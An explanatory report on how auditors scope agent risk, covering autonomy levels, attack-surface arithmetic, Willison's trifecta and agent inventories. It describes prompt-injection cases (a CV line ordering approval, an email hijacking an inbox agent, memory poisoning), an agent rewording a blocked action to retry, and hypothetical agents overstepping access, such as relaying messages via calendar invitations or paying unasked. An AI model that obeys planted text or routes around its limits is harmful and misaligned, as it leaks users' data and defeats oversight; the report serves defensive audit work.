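# How auditors scope and measure the risks of AI agents as autonomy and tool access grow

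## AI agents, their tools, and what an audit of them covers

An AI agent is an AI model with tools that let it take actions as well as produce text. A tool is a function the agent can call to read, analyse or change something outside the model, such as searching a folder, querying a database, sending an email or issuing a refund. People use agents to write software, operate web browsers and run business workflows. An audit of an agent is a structured examination of what the agent can do and what it does in practice, usually against a rule or claim about how it should behave.

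Definitions of "agent" vary a good deal. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 widely used products, uses entry conditions instead of a single definition. A product had to work with little oversight, pursue a broad goal through at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions, cope with vague requests, and have write access to a computer. Write access probably matters most to an auditor, because an agent can run malicious code that it wrote, while a chatbot mostly does harm when a person acts on its output, for example by running such code.

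### How an agent works

Every agent runs on a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the one in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Ordinary software assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, which is one use of one tool. The software, not the model, runs the call, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call.

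In a worked example from Anthropic's documentation for its agent toolkit, a developer asks the agent to fix the failing tests in one file. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures. It reads two files, edits one, runs the tests again, sees them pass, and reports that it has fixed the bug. Bigger jobs can chain dozens of tool calls. Nobody wrote the sequence of steps beforehand, and Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, count that among the main differences from traditional software, where programmers mostly fix the workflow in advance. So an auditor can read all of an agent's code and still not know what the agent will do in a given run.

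The surrounding software can also refuse a call. In Anthropic's toolkit, the developer can approve some tools in advance, block others, or have the agent ask a person. The run continues after a refusal. The model receives a rejection message instead of a result and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. The software's limits don't always cover every tool. Codex has a sandbox that limits which files and network connections a command can reach, but Bolin notes that it applies only to Codex's own command-line tool. Tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own limits.

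Many of those other tools arrive through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools. Anthropic created it and later gave it to a foundation under the Linux Foundation. An MCP server is a program that offers one or more tools in the standard format. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* reported more than 10,000 active public servers at the time of the handover. By July 2026 the project's own blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main developer kits. Downloads are not a count of users, because automated systems fetch the same package repeatedly, but the standard is plainly in wide use. According to Bolin, an MCP server can change which tools it offers while the agent is running, so a list of the agent's tools can go out of date during a run.

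An agent's action space is the set of all actions it can take through its tools and permissions. The number of tools is a poor guide to the size of that space, because a single general-purpose tool, such as the command line, allows an open-ended range of actions. Bolin prints part of a Codex tool list in which a weather tool accepts only a latitude and a longitude, while the command line accepts any command.

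Tool results go back into the prompt, so anyone who writes material that an agent reads can influence the agent. Doing this with hidden or disguised instructions is called prompt injection. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line of text in a CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model treats that line as an instruction. SQL injection, an older attack, slips commands into a database through a form on a web page, and programmers learned to stop it by keeping data strictly separate from commands. A language model only predicts the next piece of text, so it has no such separation to enforce, and David C thinks the vulnerability may never be fully fixed. When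 a model has tools, the post advises designers to plan for the worst case, in which an attacker has direct access to those tools.

### Capability, permission, autonomy and intended scope

People often run four properties of an agent together. Take a company that sets up an agent to answer customers' questions about their bills.

- Capability is what the model is able to do if nothing stops it. This one can write a correct database query, including a query that deletes every record.
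- Permission is what the agent's accounts and credentials technically allow. The engineer reused an old login, so the agent can read and change the records of all customers.
- Autonomy is how far the agent acts without a person directing or approving its steps. Here it sends its replies before anyone has read them.
- Intended scope is what the people responsible meant it to do, which was to look up the bill of the customer who is asking.

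Each of these can change without the others. A better model raises the agent's capability but doesn't change what its login can access. Requiring approval before each reply lowers the agent's autonomy, but it can still open every record with its login.

The mismatch between permission and intended scope is easy to miss because it can cause harm without any malfunction. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a company agent that reads customer records, queries an outside service, and drafts and sends an email for an employee. A day later, the recipient complains that the email contained confidential details. The agent may have passed every access check, since its job included both reading records and sending email. An auditor can look up permissions in a system but has to ask about intended scope, which may exist only in a policy document or in somebody's head.

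An agent's permissions and its autonomy can also vary separately. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes an access-control scheme that defines the two independently. At one level of the scheme, an agent may carry out a consequential action only after human or equivalent outside approval, and at the next it may act alone within fixed bounds.

### Five levels of autonomy

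*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) gives the fullest treatment of autonomy as a separate property. It defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and grades it by the role left to the user. The paper argues that autonomy is a design decision. To support this, it keeps the model, tools and computer the same and has the user ask the agent five times for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

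| Level | User's role | What the agent does with the request | Example system, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests searches, summarises on demand and completes code while the user plans and leads the work | Microsoft Copilot |
| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan for the user to edit, then reads the reports while the user analyses the data; the user can take over at any point | OpenAI Operator |
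| 3 | Consultant | Plans and does most of the work, and asks the user which literature to pursue; the user can request changes but may be unable to take over | Gemini Deep Research |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it needs a password, a key or a sign-off, for instance on the format of the report | Devin |
| 5 | Observer | Produces the whole report alone; the user can watch the logs or shut the agent down | Voyager |

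Tool access is separate from autonomy, and Feng and colleagues classify it under "agency". An agent that runs unattended all day with only a calculator has little agency and a lot of autonomy, while the reverse is true of one that has a browser and a command line but usually asks before acting.

The example shows that a developer can build the same capable model into a level 1 or a level 5 product. But it is a thought experiment, and the test Feng and colleagues propose for measuring an agent's level separates capability from design less clearly. The agent first attempts a set of tasks with no help. If it reaches a required success rate, it counts as level 5. If not, a person helps a little more each round until it reaches that rate. A stronger model would need less help and so score a higher level in the same product, which means the test measures capability at least as much as design.

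*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's agents by risk, adopts the five levels and calls for stricter controls at each step up. That seems right as a default, but a higher level may not always mean more risk. Feng and colleagues themselves note that a level 4 agent carries similar risks to a level 5 agent if it needs only one simple approval to do what the level 5 agent does alone. They also worry that approvers will click yes without paying attention, which would make a level 4 agent close to a level 5 agent in practice.

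A developer who uses Anthropic's toolkit can change the amount of human oversight with a setting, so an autonomy level describes a particular installation more than a product. The names of the levels also conflict with those in an older scale. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, compares the two scales. In the older one, "consultant" refers to the AI, which contributes only when a person calls on it, whereas in the newer one it refers to the user, and the agent leads.

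Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body test an agent and certify the highest of these levels at which it may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. The certificate would lapse when any of those change. For example, a new tool that can alter a database could create situations in which the agent should ask for approval, but nobody has checked whether it does.

### What an audit is and who carries one out

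*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that its information is accurate or that it meets the applicable standards. The paper uses "verification" for confirming a specific claim, "evaluation" for measuring or analysing a property of a system or of the organisation that runs it, and "assessment" for either or both. Its proposal concerns companies that develop the most advanced models. It does not cover a bank that runs an agent on somebody else's model, though the definition of an audit applies well enough there too.

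Other researchers use the word more narrowly. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) uses "auditing" to mean quantifying how well an agent would perform under its intended conditions of use, which Brundage and colleagues would call evaluation. Nian and colleagues mean something closer to an investigation after the fact, in which auditors reconstruct what the agent did, check it against policy, and establish who or what was responsible. These tasks need different evidence, and a company that says it has "audited" its agent may have done only one of them.

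Internal teams, government institutes and outside evaluators all do this work. Internal teams know the system and have full access to it, but they answer to the company that wants to ship it, and Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on such teams to narrow their scope or sign off early. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both government institutes, have tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then addressed. Outside evaluators include commercial firms and nonprofits such as METR, and their independence and access vary widely between engagements.

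Testing a model's answers is simpler than auditing an agent, because the auditor only has to send a question and score the reply. An agent's reply may be its least important output. Bolin points out that a coding agent's main output is often the code it has changed on the user's machine, and that its final message mainly signals the end of the turn. An auditor who scores only that message is assessing the agent's description of its work rather than the code it changed.

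The auditor therefore needs a record of the agent's actions and the steps around them. Nian and colleagues illustrate this with their earlier email example. Suppose the log contains the database query and the email, but omits that a policy check blocked the first version, that the agent reworded it and tried again, and that a person approved the second attempt. An auditor reading that log cannot tell whether the email was routine or a way around the policy. Even one missing field can make compliance impossible to determine from the log, as when a rule requires approval before a certain tool runs but the log has no field for approvals.

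An audited system also keeps changing. It consists of a model, tools, credentials, settings and the software that connects them, and a change to any of these can invalidate a finding. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds.

### Three questions for the auditor

What can the agent do? An auditor answers this largely without watching it work, by drawing up an agent inventory: a structured record of its tools, permissions, data, autonomy, approval steps and logs. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), a proposed audit protocol, starts there, and has a third party check the list against the systems that issue the agent's identities and store its passwords. (It ends with an opinion signed by a named human. No AI may issue it.)

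An inventory does not show how an agent behaves. The bill-answering agent can delete every customer record, but it may never come close to doing so, or it may do so the first time a customer's message contains a sentence that triggers it. Evidence of an agent's behavior comes from controlled tests, records of everyday use and incidents, and is always a sample.

What should the auditor examine first? Thorough audits cost more, so a company with hundreds of agents cannot study each one closely. Even a single agent with a command line has more possible actions than anyone could test. Someone therefore has to set the audit scope (the systems, access, behaviours and period the audit will cover) early, while the answers to the other two questions are still mostly guesses.

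## Why risk can grow faster than the number of tools

There are several arguments that risk can grow faster than the number of tools, so an agent with twelve tools may be more than twice as risky as one with six. An auditor who counts tools to set a scope before seeing much evidence could therefore underestimate the risk. These arguments rest on definitions and arithmetic, not observations of agents, so they can show how harm becomes possible but not how often it happens.

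### The attack surface

Software security had this problem long before agents. A program's attack surface is the set of ways an adversary can get into it and potentially cause damage. *A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata and Wing, 2011) measures it by listing the functions through which data enters or leaves the program (its entry and exit points), its communication channels, and the stored files that an attacker might also be able to read or write. Each item is weighted by the damage an attacker could do with it divided by the effort of gaining the access rights to use it. Adding up the weights gives separate scores for functions, channels and stored data.

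Manadhata, Tan and colleagues had earlier tried the method on two mail servers and two file-transfer servers in *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface* (2007). They give a function a damage value of 5 if it runs with full administrator privileges and 3 if it runs with an ordinary user's privileges. Effort is 1 if anyone can reach the function and 3 if it sits behind a login. The score is damage divided by effort, so an administrator function open to everyone scores 5/1 = 5, while an ordinary function behind a login scores 3/3 = 1. A plain count would treat the two as equal, which Manadhata and colleagues call misleading.

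The weights are a matter of judgement, and they can change which system looks safer. Of the two file-transfer servers, ProFTPD had 107 entry and exit points and Wu-FTPD had 109. With small gaps between the damage values and large gaps between the effort values, ProFTPD scored 350 and Wu-FTPD 445, so ProFTPD looked safer. With much larger gaps between the damage values, ProFTPD scored 1,785 and Wu-FTPD 1,672, so Wu-FTPD looked safer. Anyone scoring agents this way would have to decide how much worse it is to send an email than to delete a folder, and that decision could change the ranking.

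Manadhata and Wing also prove a theorem that is probably the closest thing to a formal argument for "more tools, more risk". If two programs are alike except that one has extra entry points, every potential attack on the smaller program is also a potential attack on the larger one, and the larger one has additional potential attacks. But they define a "potential attack" as any sequence of actions that includes at least one exchange with the outside world, and nearly all such sequences are harmless.

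The measure has important gaps when applied to agents. It assumes an adversary, so it leaves out harm an agent does by mistake. It covers technical damage, such as gaining administrator rights, but not financial loss. It also gives a command line one weight, as if it were a single function.

It also mismeasures effort. In ordinary software, an attacker who wants to use a function behind a login has to get the login. An agent already has it, so if the agent also reads text from strangers, an attacker may only need to write to it. Suppose an agent has five powerful functions behind a login. On the 2007 scale they score 5 × 5/3, or about 8.3. If the agent then gets a tool that reads incoming email, which anyone can send, the effort of reaching each function could drop from 3 to 1. The five functions would then score 25, triple their old score, even without counting the new tool itself. This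 calculation is crude because it assumes that the agent obeys whatever the email tells it to do, but it shows how a tool that can only read might add more risk than one that can act.

### Counting combinations

A simpler argument is to count combinations of tools, without the weights. An agent with 6 tools has 15 possible pairs of tools (6 × 5 / 2) and 216 possible sequences of three tool calls (6 × 6 × 6), if order matters and the agent can reuse tools. Adding a seventh tool increases the number of tools by 17%, the number of pairs by 40% (to 21) and the number of sequences by 59% (to 343).

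| Tools | Pairs | Three-call sequences | Four-call sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15 | 216 | 1,296 |
| 7 | 21 | 343 | 2,401 |

Here, a longer run adds more possible sequences of calls than an extra tool does. Letting a six-tool agent make four calls instead of three multiplies the number of sequences by six, from 216 to 1,296, which is far more than a seventh tool would add. A count of tools doesn't reflect the sequences an agent gains by working longer before anybody checks on it.

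The argument has some merit. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies' security teams, lists failures to test for, including approved capabilities that combine to produce a business effect nobody intended. A reviewer who approves tools one at a time will not see this kind of failure.

But 343 is close to meaningless as an estimate of risk. Most of the sequences are harmless, such as looking up the weather, doing a sum and looking up the weather again, and many differ only in the order of their steps. The number of routes to a bad outcome also doesn't show how likely the agent is to take one. Reading the 59% as a 59% rise in risk means treating every sequence as equally dangerous, which is the mistake Manadhata and colleagues warned about with entry points.

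The count also doesn't measure how dangerous a single sequence can be, so it isn't even a safe upper bound on risk. Reading a file and then sending an email counts as one sequence of two calls, whether the file is a lunch menu and the email is routine or the file is the payroll and the email is a serious breach.

### Following the information

Auditors can reduce the number of combinations by asking what a particular harm requires. The best-known example is data theft. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, identified three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: the agent has access to private data, it is exposed to untrusted content (text or images that an attacker could control), and it can send information out. The attacker uses prompt injection to make the agent fetch the private data and send it to them. Removing any one of the three conditions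 prevents this theft.

Suppose an agent has two tools that read private data, two that read untrusted content and two that send data out. There are 20 ways to choose three tools from the six. Only 8 of them (2 × 2 × 2) include one tool of each kind and so complete the path. With the other 12, the agent can't leak data this way, whatever order it uses the tools in.

The order in which a company adds the tools shows something that the total hides.

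| Tools the agent has | Sets of three tools | Sets that complete the path |
|---|---|---|
| 2 for private data, 2 for untrusted content | 4 | 0 |
| The same, plus 1 that sends out | 10 | 4 |
| The same, plus 2 that send out | 20 | 8 |
| All six, plus a calculator | 35 | 8 |
| All six, plus a command line with file and network access | 35 | 23 |

The first outward tool takes the agent from no complete paths to four, while the calculator adds 15 new sets but no paths. This kind of risk rises in steps, and their size depends on whether the new tool fills a missing role. For an agent with all its tools available at once, the difference between four paths and eight may matter little, since an attacker needs only one. The number matters more to whoever has to close the paths, because removing one of the two outward tools leaves four open and removing both leaves none.

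The table assumes that each of the six ordinary tools has only one role, but a real tool can have several. A tool that reads email supplies both private data and untrusted content, because anyone can write to the inbox. Outward channels are easy to overlook. Willison points out that any tool that can make a web request can carry data out, even if it only loads an image. GitHub's MCP server had all three roles. It could read public issues filed by strangers, read private code repositories, and open pull requests (proposed code changes) that exposed what it had read. A command line with access to files and the network can also fill all three roles, so an agent with only that tool has a complete path even though there are no pairs of tools to count.

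Willison worries most about people who mix tools from different suppliers, which MCP makes easy. A supplier can fix a vulnerability in its own product, but no supplier is responsible for the combination a user puts together.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned the conditions into a design rule and widened the third condition. The rule allows an agent no more than two of these properties in one session: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three must be supervised, for example by a person who approves its actions. Meta's example is an assistant that manages an inbox, which an attacker could hijack with a spam email that tells it to forward the owner's messages. The developer can block this attack by letting the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, by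 giving it no real private data, or by letting it send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

The wider third property matters because theft is only one kind of harm. Willison, who devised the trifecta, welcomed the change for that reason in *New prompt injection papers* (2025). Posting as simonw in a forum discussion of the same title, Willison also objected that Meta's diagram showed the combination of untrusted input and the power to change things as safe, although it can do harm without any private data. For example, an agent that reads strangers' web pages and can post messages could send spam. Meta lists spam, ordinary mistakes and excessive privileges among the problems the rule does not solve, and presents the rule as a supplement to giving agents as little access as possible.

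The limit also applies to one session at a time, but an agent with lasting memory can carry an instruction from one session to the next. In comments to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Anthropic (2026) describes how an attacker can put misleading content in a document that the agent saves as a note and acts on later, long after the checks on incoming text have run. An agent could therefore obey the Rule of Two in each session and still complete the path across two of them. Kim and colleagues treat memory as one of seven features of an agent's design that can widen its attack surface as they become more flexible. Tools are another, so counting only tools leaves out the other six.

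An attack on a complete path may still fail, depending on how often the agent obeys planted text. Willison's newsletter reports an October 2025 experiment in which 14 researchers, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. By repeatedly adjusting their attacks to each defence, they got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time. Most of the defences had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. Models and defences have changed since, but the result is a good reason to treat a complete path as open until somebody has tested it with an attacker who adapts.

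### Deployment against defence

So far the arguments have ignored defence. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, puts it into an economic model of a company that chooses how widely to deploy AI and how much to spend on security. The probability of a successful attack is

p = a / (a + d)

where a is the extent of deployment and d is the defensive effort. Economists call this a contest function, because the two sides' efforts compete for the outcome. If a and d are both 1, then p is 1/2, or 0.50. If the company doubles its deployment and leaves its defence alone, p is 2/3, or about 0.67.

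The probability rises by a third when deployment doubles, so it grows more slowly than deployment. Expected loss, which is the probability multiplied by the damage, grows faster than deployment. Choi assumes that a breach does more damage when deployment is wider, because it has further to spread. In the example, the probability goes up by a factor of 1.33 and the damage by a factor of 2, so the expected loss is about 2.7 times what it was.

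The result depends on defence staying fixed. If the company doubles d as well, p goes back to 0.50 and the expected loss doubles, in line with deployment. Choi shows that a company which spends the optimal amount would do this, because in the basic model the best level of defence rises in proportion to deployment, so p doesn't depend on deployment. The move from 0.50 to 0.67 therefore describes a company whose security has fallen behind. Such companies may well be common, but that doesn't follow from the model.

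Choi also considers a harsher version in which the attack surface grows faster than deployment. One possible reason is that attackers can concentrate on a single weak point while defenders have to cover all of them. If the surface grows with the square of deployment, for instance, doubling both deployment and defence still raises p from 1/2 to 4/6, the same 0.67 as before. The estimated risk therefore depends heavily on which version is closer to the truth, and Choi chose the basic one because it is easier to work with.

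The letter a stands for an index of how deeply a company has built AI into its work, not for a number of tools, so an auditor can't enter "seven tools" into the formula and get a probability. The model also lets a more capable AI cause more damage only when it comes with wider access, so upgrading the AI without widening its access leaves the calculated damage unchanged. Choi is explicit that this is a condition of the model, not a finding. The paper cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 74% of organisations gave agents more privileges than necessary, but Choi accepts that such surveys don't show access rising with capability.

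### New risk or inherited access

Cosgrove (2026) takes a different view in *AI agents don't create new risk. They inherit it*, an opinion piece for TechRadar, arguing that agents amplify existing risks through the access they inherit. The billing agent's old login strongly supports this view. It was dangerous before the agent existed, since a careless employee or a thief with the password could have wiped every customer's records. The login's permissions limit the damage the agent can do with it, and the company could have lowered that limit at any time by issuing a narrower login. On this view, there is little point in counting ten tools that share one login, because together they can reach no more of the database than the login allows.

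Many companies seem to agree, at least about the remedy. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reports that the most common position in responses to NIST's request for comments on agent security, shared by Amazon and Microsoft, was that NIST should extend its existing security frameworks rather than build a new regime. The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, told NIST that agentic AI is an evolution of AI and not a new paradigm, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law. These companies have an interest in avoiding new rules, but they may still be right about access.

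Risk depends on both the maximum damage an agent could do and how likely it is to do that much. The agent can change that likelihood without any new permission.

Agents' speed is part of the reason. OpenAI's guide compares how an employee, a conventional program and an agent process invoices when a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and hold up the work. The employee sees that renewing it is a new commitment and asks someone. The program stops because no rule covers the case. The agent may decide that renewal helps with its task and try to pay, and both the supplier and the amount may be within its limits. The agent may have neither the employee's judgement nor the program's rigidity to stop it, yet it works as fast as the program. It can therefore repeat a mistake many times before anyone looks, where an employee would have made it once.

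Agents also chain actions across systems, which the Cybersecurity Coalition lists as something that sets them apart from traditional software. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that has no access to the personnel system but works out people's salaries from budget documents, public information and offer letters in shared storage. The agent had permission to read every one of those documents, so a document-by-document access review would have found nothing wrong. An employee could do the same but would need a motive and time, whereas the agent only needs a task for which salaries are useful. Anthropic adds that NIST defines a security incident partly as something that happens "without lawful authority", and this agent arguably had authority for everything it did.

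A more capable model can raise the risk even with the same tools and the same login, which is the strongest challenge to the inherited-risk view. In another of Anthropic's examples, an agent without access to email finds that it can pass on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. The calendar tool always allowed this, but a weaker model might never have discovered it. Anthropic and Choi disagree here, because in Choi's model greater capability leads to damage only through wider access. Anthropic's examples are hypothetical, so they show that capability can add risk without wider access, but not that this is common.

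Greater capability can also lower risk. Anthropic describes an agent that is told to delete all emails from the last month and all emails from a certain person. The user wants to delete only the emails that meet both conditions, but the agent deletes every email that meets either. A model that is better at understanding what people mean would presumably make fewer such mistakes, even as it finds more ways to act that nobody thought to block. An auditor can't assume that these two effects cancel out when a company changes the model.

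Part of the dispute is over what counts as a new risk. The *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, takes the middle position that agents carry over many of the risks of their underlying models and add others because of what they can do. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement among those who wrote to NIST on two compatible points, that agents bring novel threats and that established security principles still apply but need adapting.

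The inherited-access view is right that an audit of the billing agent should start with its login, which determines the worst that can happen. Narrowing the login's access helps whether the danger comes from a thief, an employee or an agent. But two agents with the same login can carry very different risks. OpenAI's guide describes the difference with the term "maximum completed effect", the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before it needs another independent decision. If the billing agent can delete records unprompted, its maximum completed effect is the loss of every customer's record. If the database refuses any deletion until a person confirms it, the agent can do much less alone, even with the same login and tools.

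## Listing tools, permissions and action types from code and configuration

An auditor can learn a good deal about an agent without running it. For example, the auditor can read the billing agent's code, its settings and the database's access rules to find out whether the agent needs a person's confirmation before deleting a record. Reading is safe, takes little effort, and covers actions the agent could take but never has. The auditor uses the findings to build an agent inventory, and the hard part is making its entries accurate.

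### From source code to inventory

The auditor lists the agent's tools first. Developers usually build agents with a framework, a library of ready-made code, and each framework has its own way of declaring a tool. In LangChain, for example, the developer writes "@tool" above a function to offer it to the model. Other tools come from MCP servers named in a configuration file. The auditor reads each function and everything it calls, and notes which files, databases and outside services it touches. Ordinary code scanners don't help much with this. *Agent Audit* (2026), which presents a scanner for agents, points out that they don't recognize tool boundaries or MCP configurations.

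The code shows which password or key a tool uses but usually not what the credential allows, so the auditor has to look up its permissions in the system that issued it.

Approval rules can be harder to list because they may sit in several files. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes how one of them, OpenCode, combines rules from five layers: the product's defaults, the built-in agent, the user's configuration, the particular agent and the current session. The last matching rule applies, so a strict rule in the user's configuration has no effect if the session's rules relax it. OpenCode's defaults allow almost everything inside the project folder and ask a person only in a few cases, such as when a command reaches outside it. Codex's defaults take the opposite approach. In OpenCode, a rule that denies a tool completely also hides it from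 the model, so the auditor has to work through the permission rules to know which tools the agent has.

Configuration files for AI agents often don't specify permissions. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) searched 6,145 configuration files for AI coding agents and found explicit permissions in 31 of them, or 0.5%. The figure for GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs on code, was 33% of 24,436 files. The comparison is a little unfair, because some of the agent files mainly contain advice to the model and the permissions may be set elsewhere. If no file sets permissions, the product's defaults apply, and the auditor needs to know what they are in the installed version.

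### Two classifications from NIST

Uncategorized lists of tools are hard to compare across agents. NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium* (August 2025) offers two ways to sort tools, both developed from a workshop with about 140 experts.

One taxonomy sorts an agent's tools by function. Perception tools let the model take in information, for example from a database or a web search. Reasoning tools help it plan, calculate or remember. Action tools let it affect the world directly by logging in to accounts, running code, operating a computer, making phone calls, moving a robot arm or instructing other agents.

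The other sorts them by access, and places example systems in a grid.

| Environment | Read only | Constrained write | Write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | Answering questions from a set of stored documents | Using one application through its own interface | Coding agent in a trusted code repository |
| Untrusted | Deep research on the open web | Browser use | Full computer use |

The access grid is more useful for an audit than the functional labels, because its lower row identifies agents that read text an attacker could have written. The functional labels can mislead because they class web search as perception, although it can also send data out, and memory as reasoning, although it can carry an attacker's instructions into a later session.

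Neither scheme records whether an action is reversible, so saving a draft and paying a supplier both count as "write". Workshop participants discussed reversibility as part of a risk-based approach, one of seven approaches they considered. The others were based on function, access, reliability, the form in which the agent uses the tool, how easily people can monitor it, and autonomy. NIST notes that a risk-based scheme depends on how a company deploys the tool, so an auditor can't determine the risk from the tool alone. Some participants suggested combining several schemes, which is roughly what an inventory with several columns does.

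### Scoring autonomy by reading code

The developer's settings also show how independently an agent can act. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) tried scoring this from the code that controls the model, using the open-source framework AutoGen. They rated five attributes at three levels. The first two attributes in the table concern the agent's impact, and the other three human oversight.

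| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Preset tools for specific actions | Runs code, so can do almost anything |
| Environment | Limits on internet, memory and computing power | Runs in a container that protects the host machine | Reaches both the internet and the host machine |
| Orchestration | Fixed sequence of steps | Flexible, with a limit on the number of steps | No set end |
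| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Consults the user about when to stop | Never consults the user |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs |

The raters look for particular settings, such as AutoGen's setting for human input, whose values "always", "terminate" and "never" correspond to the three levels. They give orchestration the highest score if the code sets no maximum number of rounds.

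Three researchers scored ten applications. Eight got the highest rating for actions, and seven got it for never consulting the user. Most developers had kept AutoGen's defaults for human oversight, which suggests that the people who set a framework's defaults have a lot of influence over the agents built with it. Composio was an exception, as it consistently ran code outside the protective container that AutoGen uses by default.

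The raters agreed reasonably well overall, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.64, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. They agreed best on orchestration (0.67) and human involvement (0.65), less well on environment (0.60) and observability (0.47), and worst on actions (0.30), which is awkward because actions are the core of an inventory. Cihon and colleagues explain that developers can add their own tools or a second framework, and neither appears in AutoGen's settings. The figure for actions may also be low partly because kappa tends to fall when nearly every case belongs in one category.

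The human-involvement score is hard to assign when an outer agent consults the user but runs several inner agents that never do. It is also unclear how to rank an agent that asks once after trying several searches against one that asks after every click. The ranking might depend on which actions need approval, which this scale does not record.

*ACaM* (Santra, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that automates much of the reading. The method traces how data moves through an agent's code, then has a language model answer only the questions that tracing can't settle, such as whether a check on a user's role controls access to something. The language model can't overrule facts the tracing has established. The method records a fixed set of 19 properties for each part of the agent, including whether that part reads secrets, contacts outside services or runs generated code.

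Their worked example has two tools. One fetches news headlines and leaves its access key in memory that both tools share. The other sends everything in that memory to a service that stores the user's preferences. Each looks harmless, but together they send the key to a service that doesn't need it.

On 24 agents that the researchers had labelled by hand, ACaM scored 98.3% on F1, a measure that penalises both missed and falsely reported properties. Tracing alone scored 93.4%, and language models alone scored 81.4%, even when the researchers took the best of twelve setups for each agent. The full method took about a minute and cost about 77 cents per agent, so a company could afford to inspect every agent whose source code it has. However, the method reads only Python, and the test set is less varied than its size suggests because 14 of the 24 agents were altered copies of the other ten.

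Once any tool's output reaches the model, ACaM treats every other tool the model can call as a possible recipient of that output. This worst-case assumption is right for an inventory. When ACaM can't resolve a piece of code, it records "unknown" instead of "safe", which is also good practice when filling in an inventory by hand.

### A bill of materials for agents

Software companies already use a structured list called a software bill of materials, which records the components in a program so that customers can check them for known flaws. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *AgentRiskBOM*, propose an equivalent that records what an agent may do. It has ten groups of fields:

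- the agent's identity, including its owner and purpose
- the model
- prompts and the rules for changing them
- tools, with their permissions, side effects and risk tier
- memory and data sources
- orchestration, such as the maximum number of steps and any sandbox
- autonomy and authority, including approval steps and an emergency stop
- communication with other agents
- audit logs
- provenance, meaning who or what produced the record and when

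A company can also mark a field "unknown", "not applicable" or "inherited" from another document, so it doesn't have to reveal its prompts to complete the form.

Dutta and Moharir produced records for 13 open-source agents, including Aider, OpenHands and AutoGPT. They then used a formula to score each agent out of 100 from six inputs: the autonomy level, the riskiest tool, the sensitivity of the data, exposure to the outside world, how long memory persists, and weak governance. The weak governance input rises when, for example, a high-risk tool has no approval step or the agent has no emergency stop. The average score was 53.5. AutoGPT scored highest, at 71.0, and was the only agent in the "High" band. None was "Critical" or "Low".

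A separate rule flags an agent for priority review if it is at least A3 on the scheme's autonomy scale and has a tool of at least tier T4. This rule flagged 7 of the 13 agents, at least six of which scored below "High". The rule and the score can differ because the rule uses only autonomy and the riskiest tool, while the score also includes the other four inputs. A second formula with different weights ranked the agents in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.73, but gave them the same label only 46% of the time. The order is therefore more reliable than the labels, and Dutta and Moharir recommend the score only for deciding where people should look.

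To test whether the format reveals changes, they also made 33 random changes to the records, such as adding a tool, removing an approval step or turning off logging. A program that compared the old and new versions found and correctly classified all 33, as one would expect when comparing two structured files. A company could use the same program to block a release until somebody reviews the change, but the program can't detect a change that nobody entered in the record.

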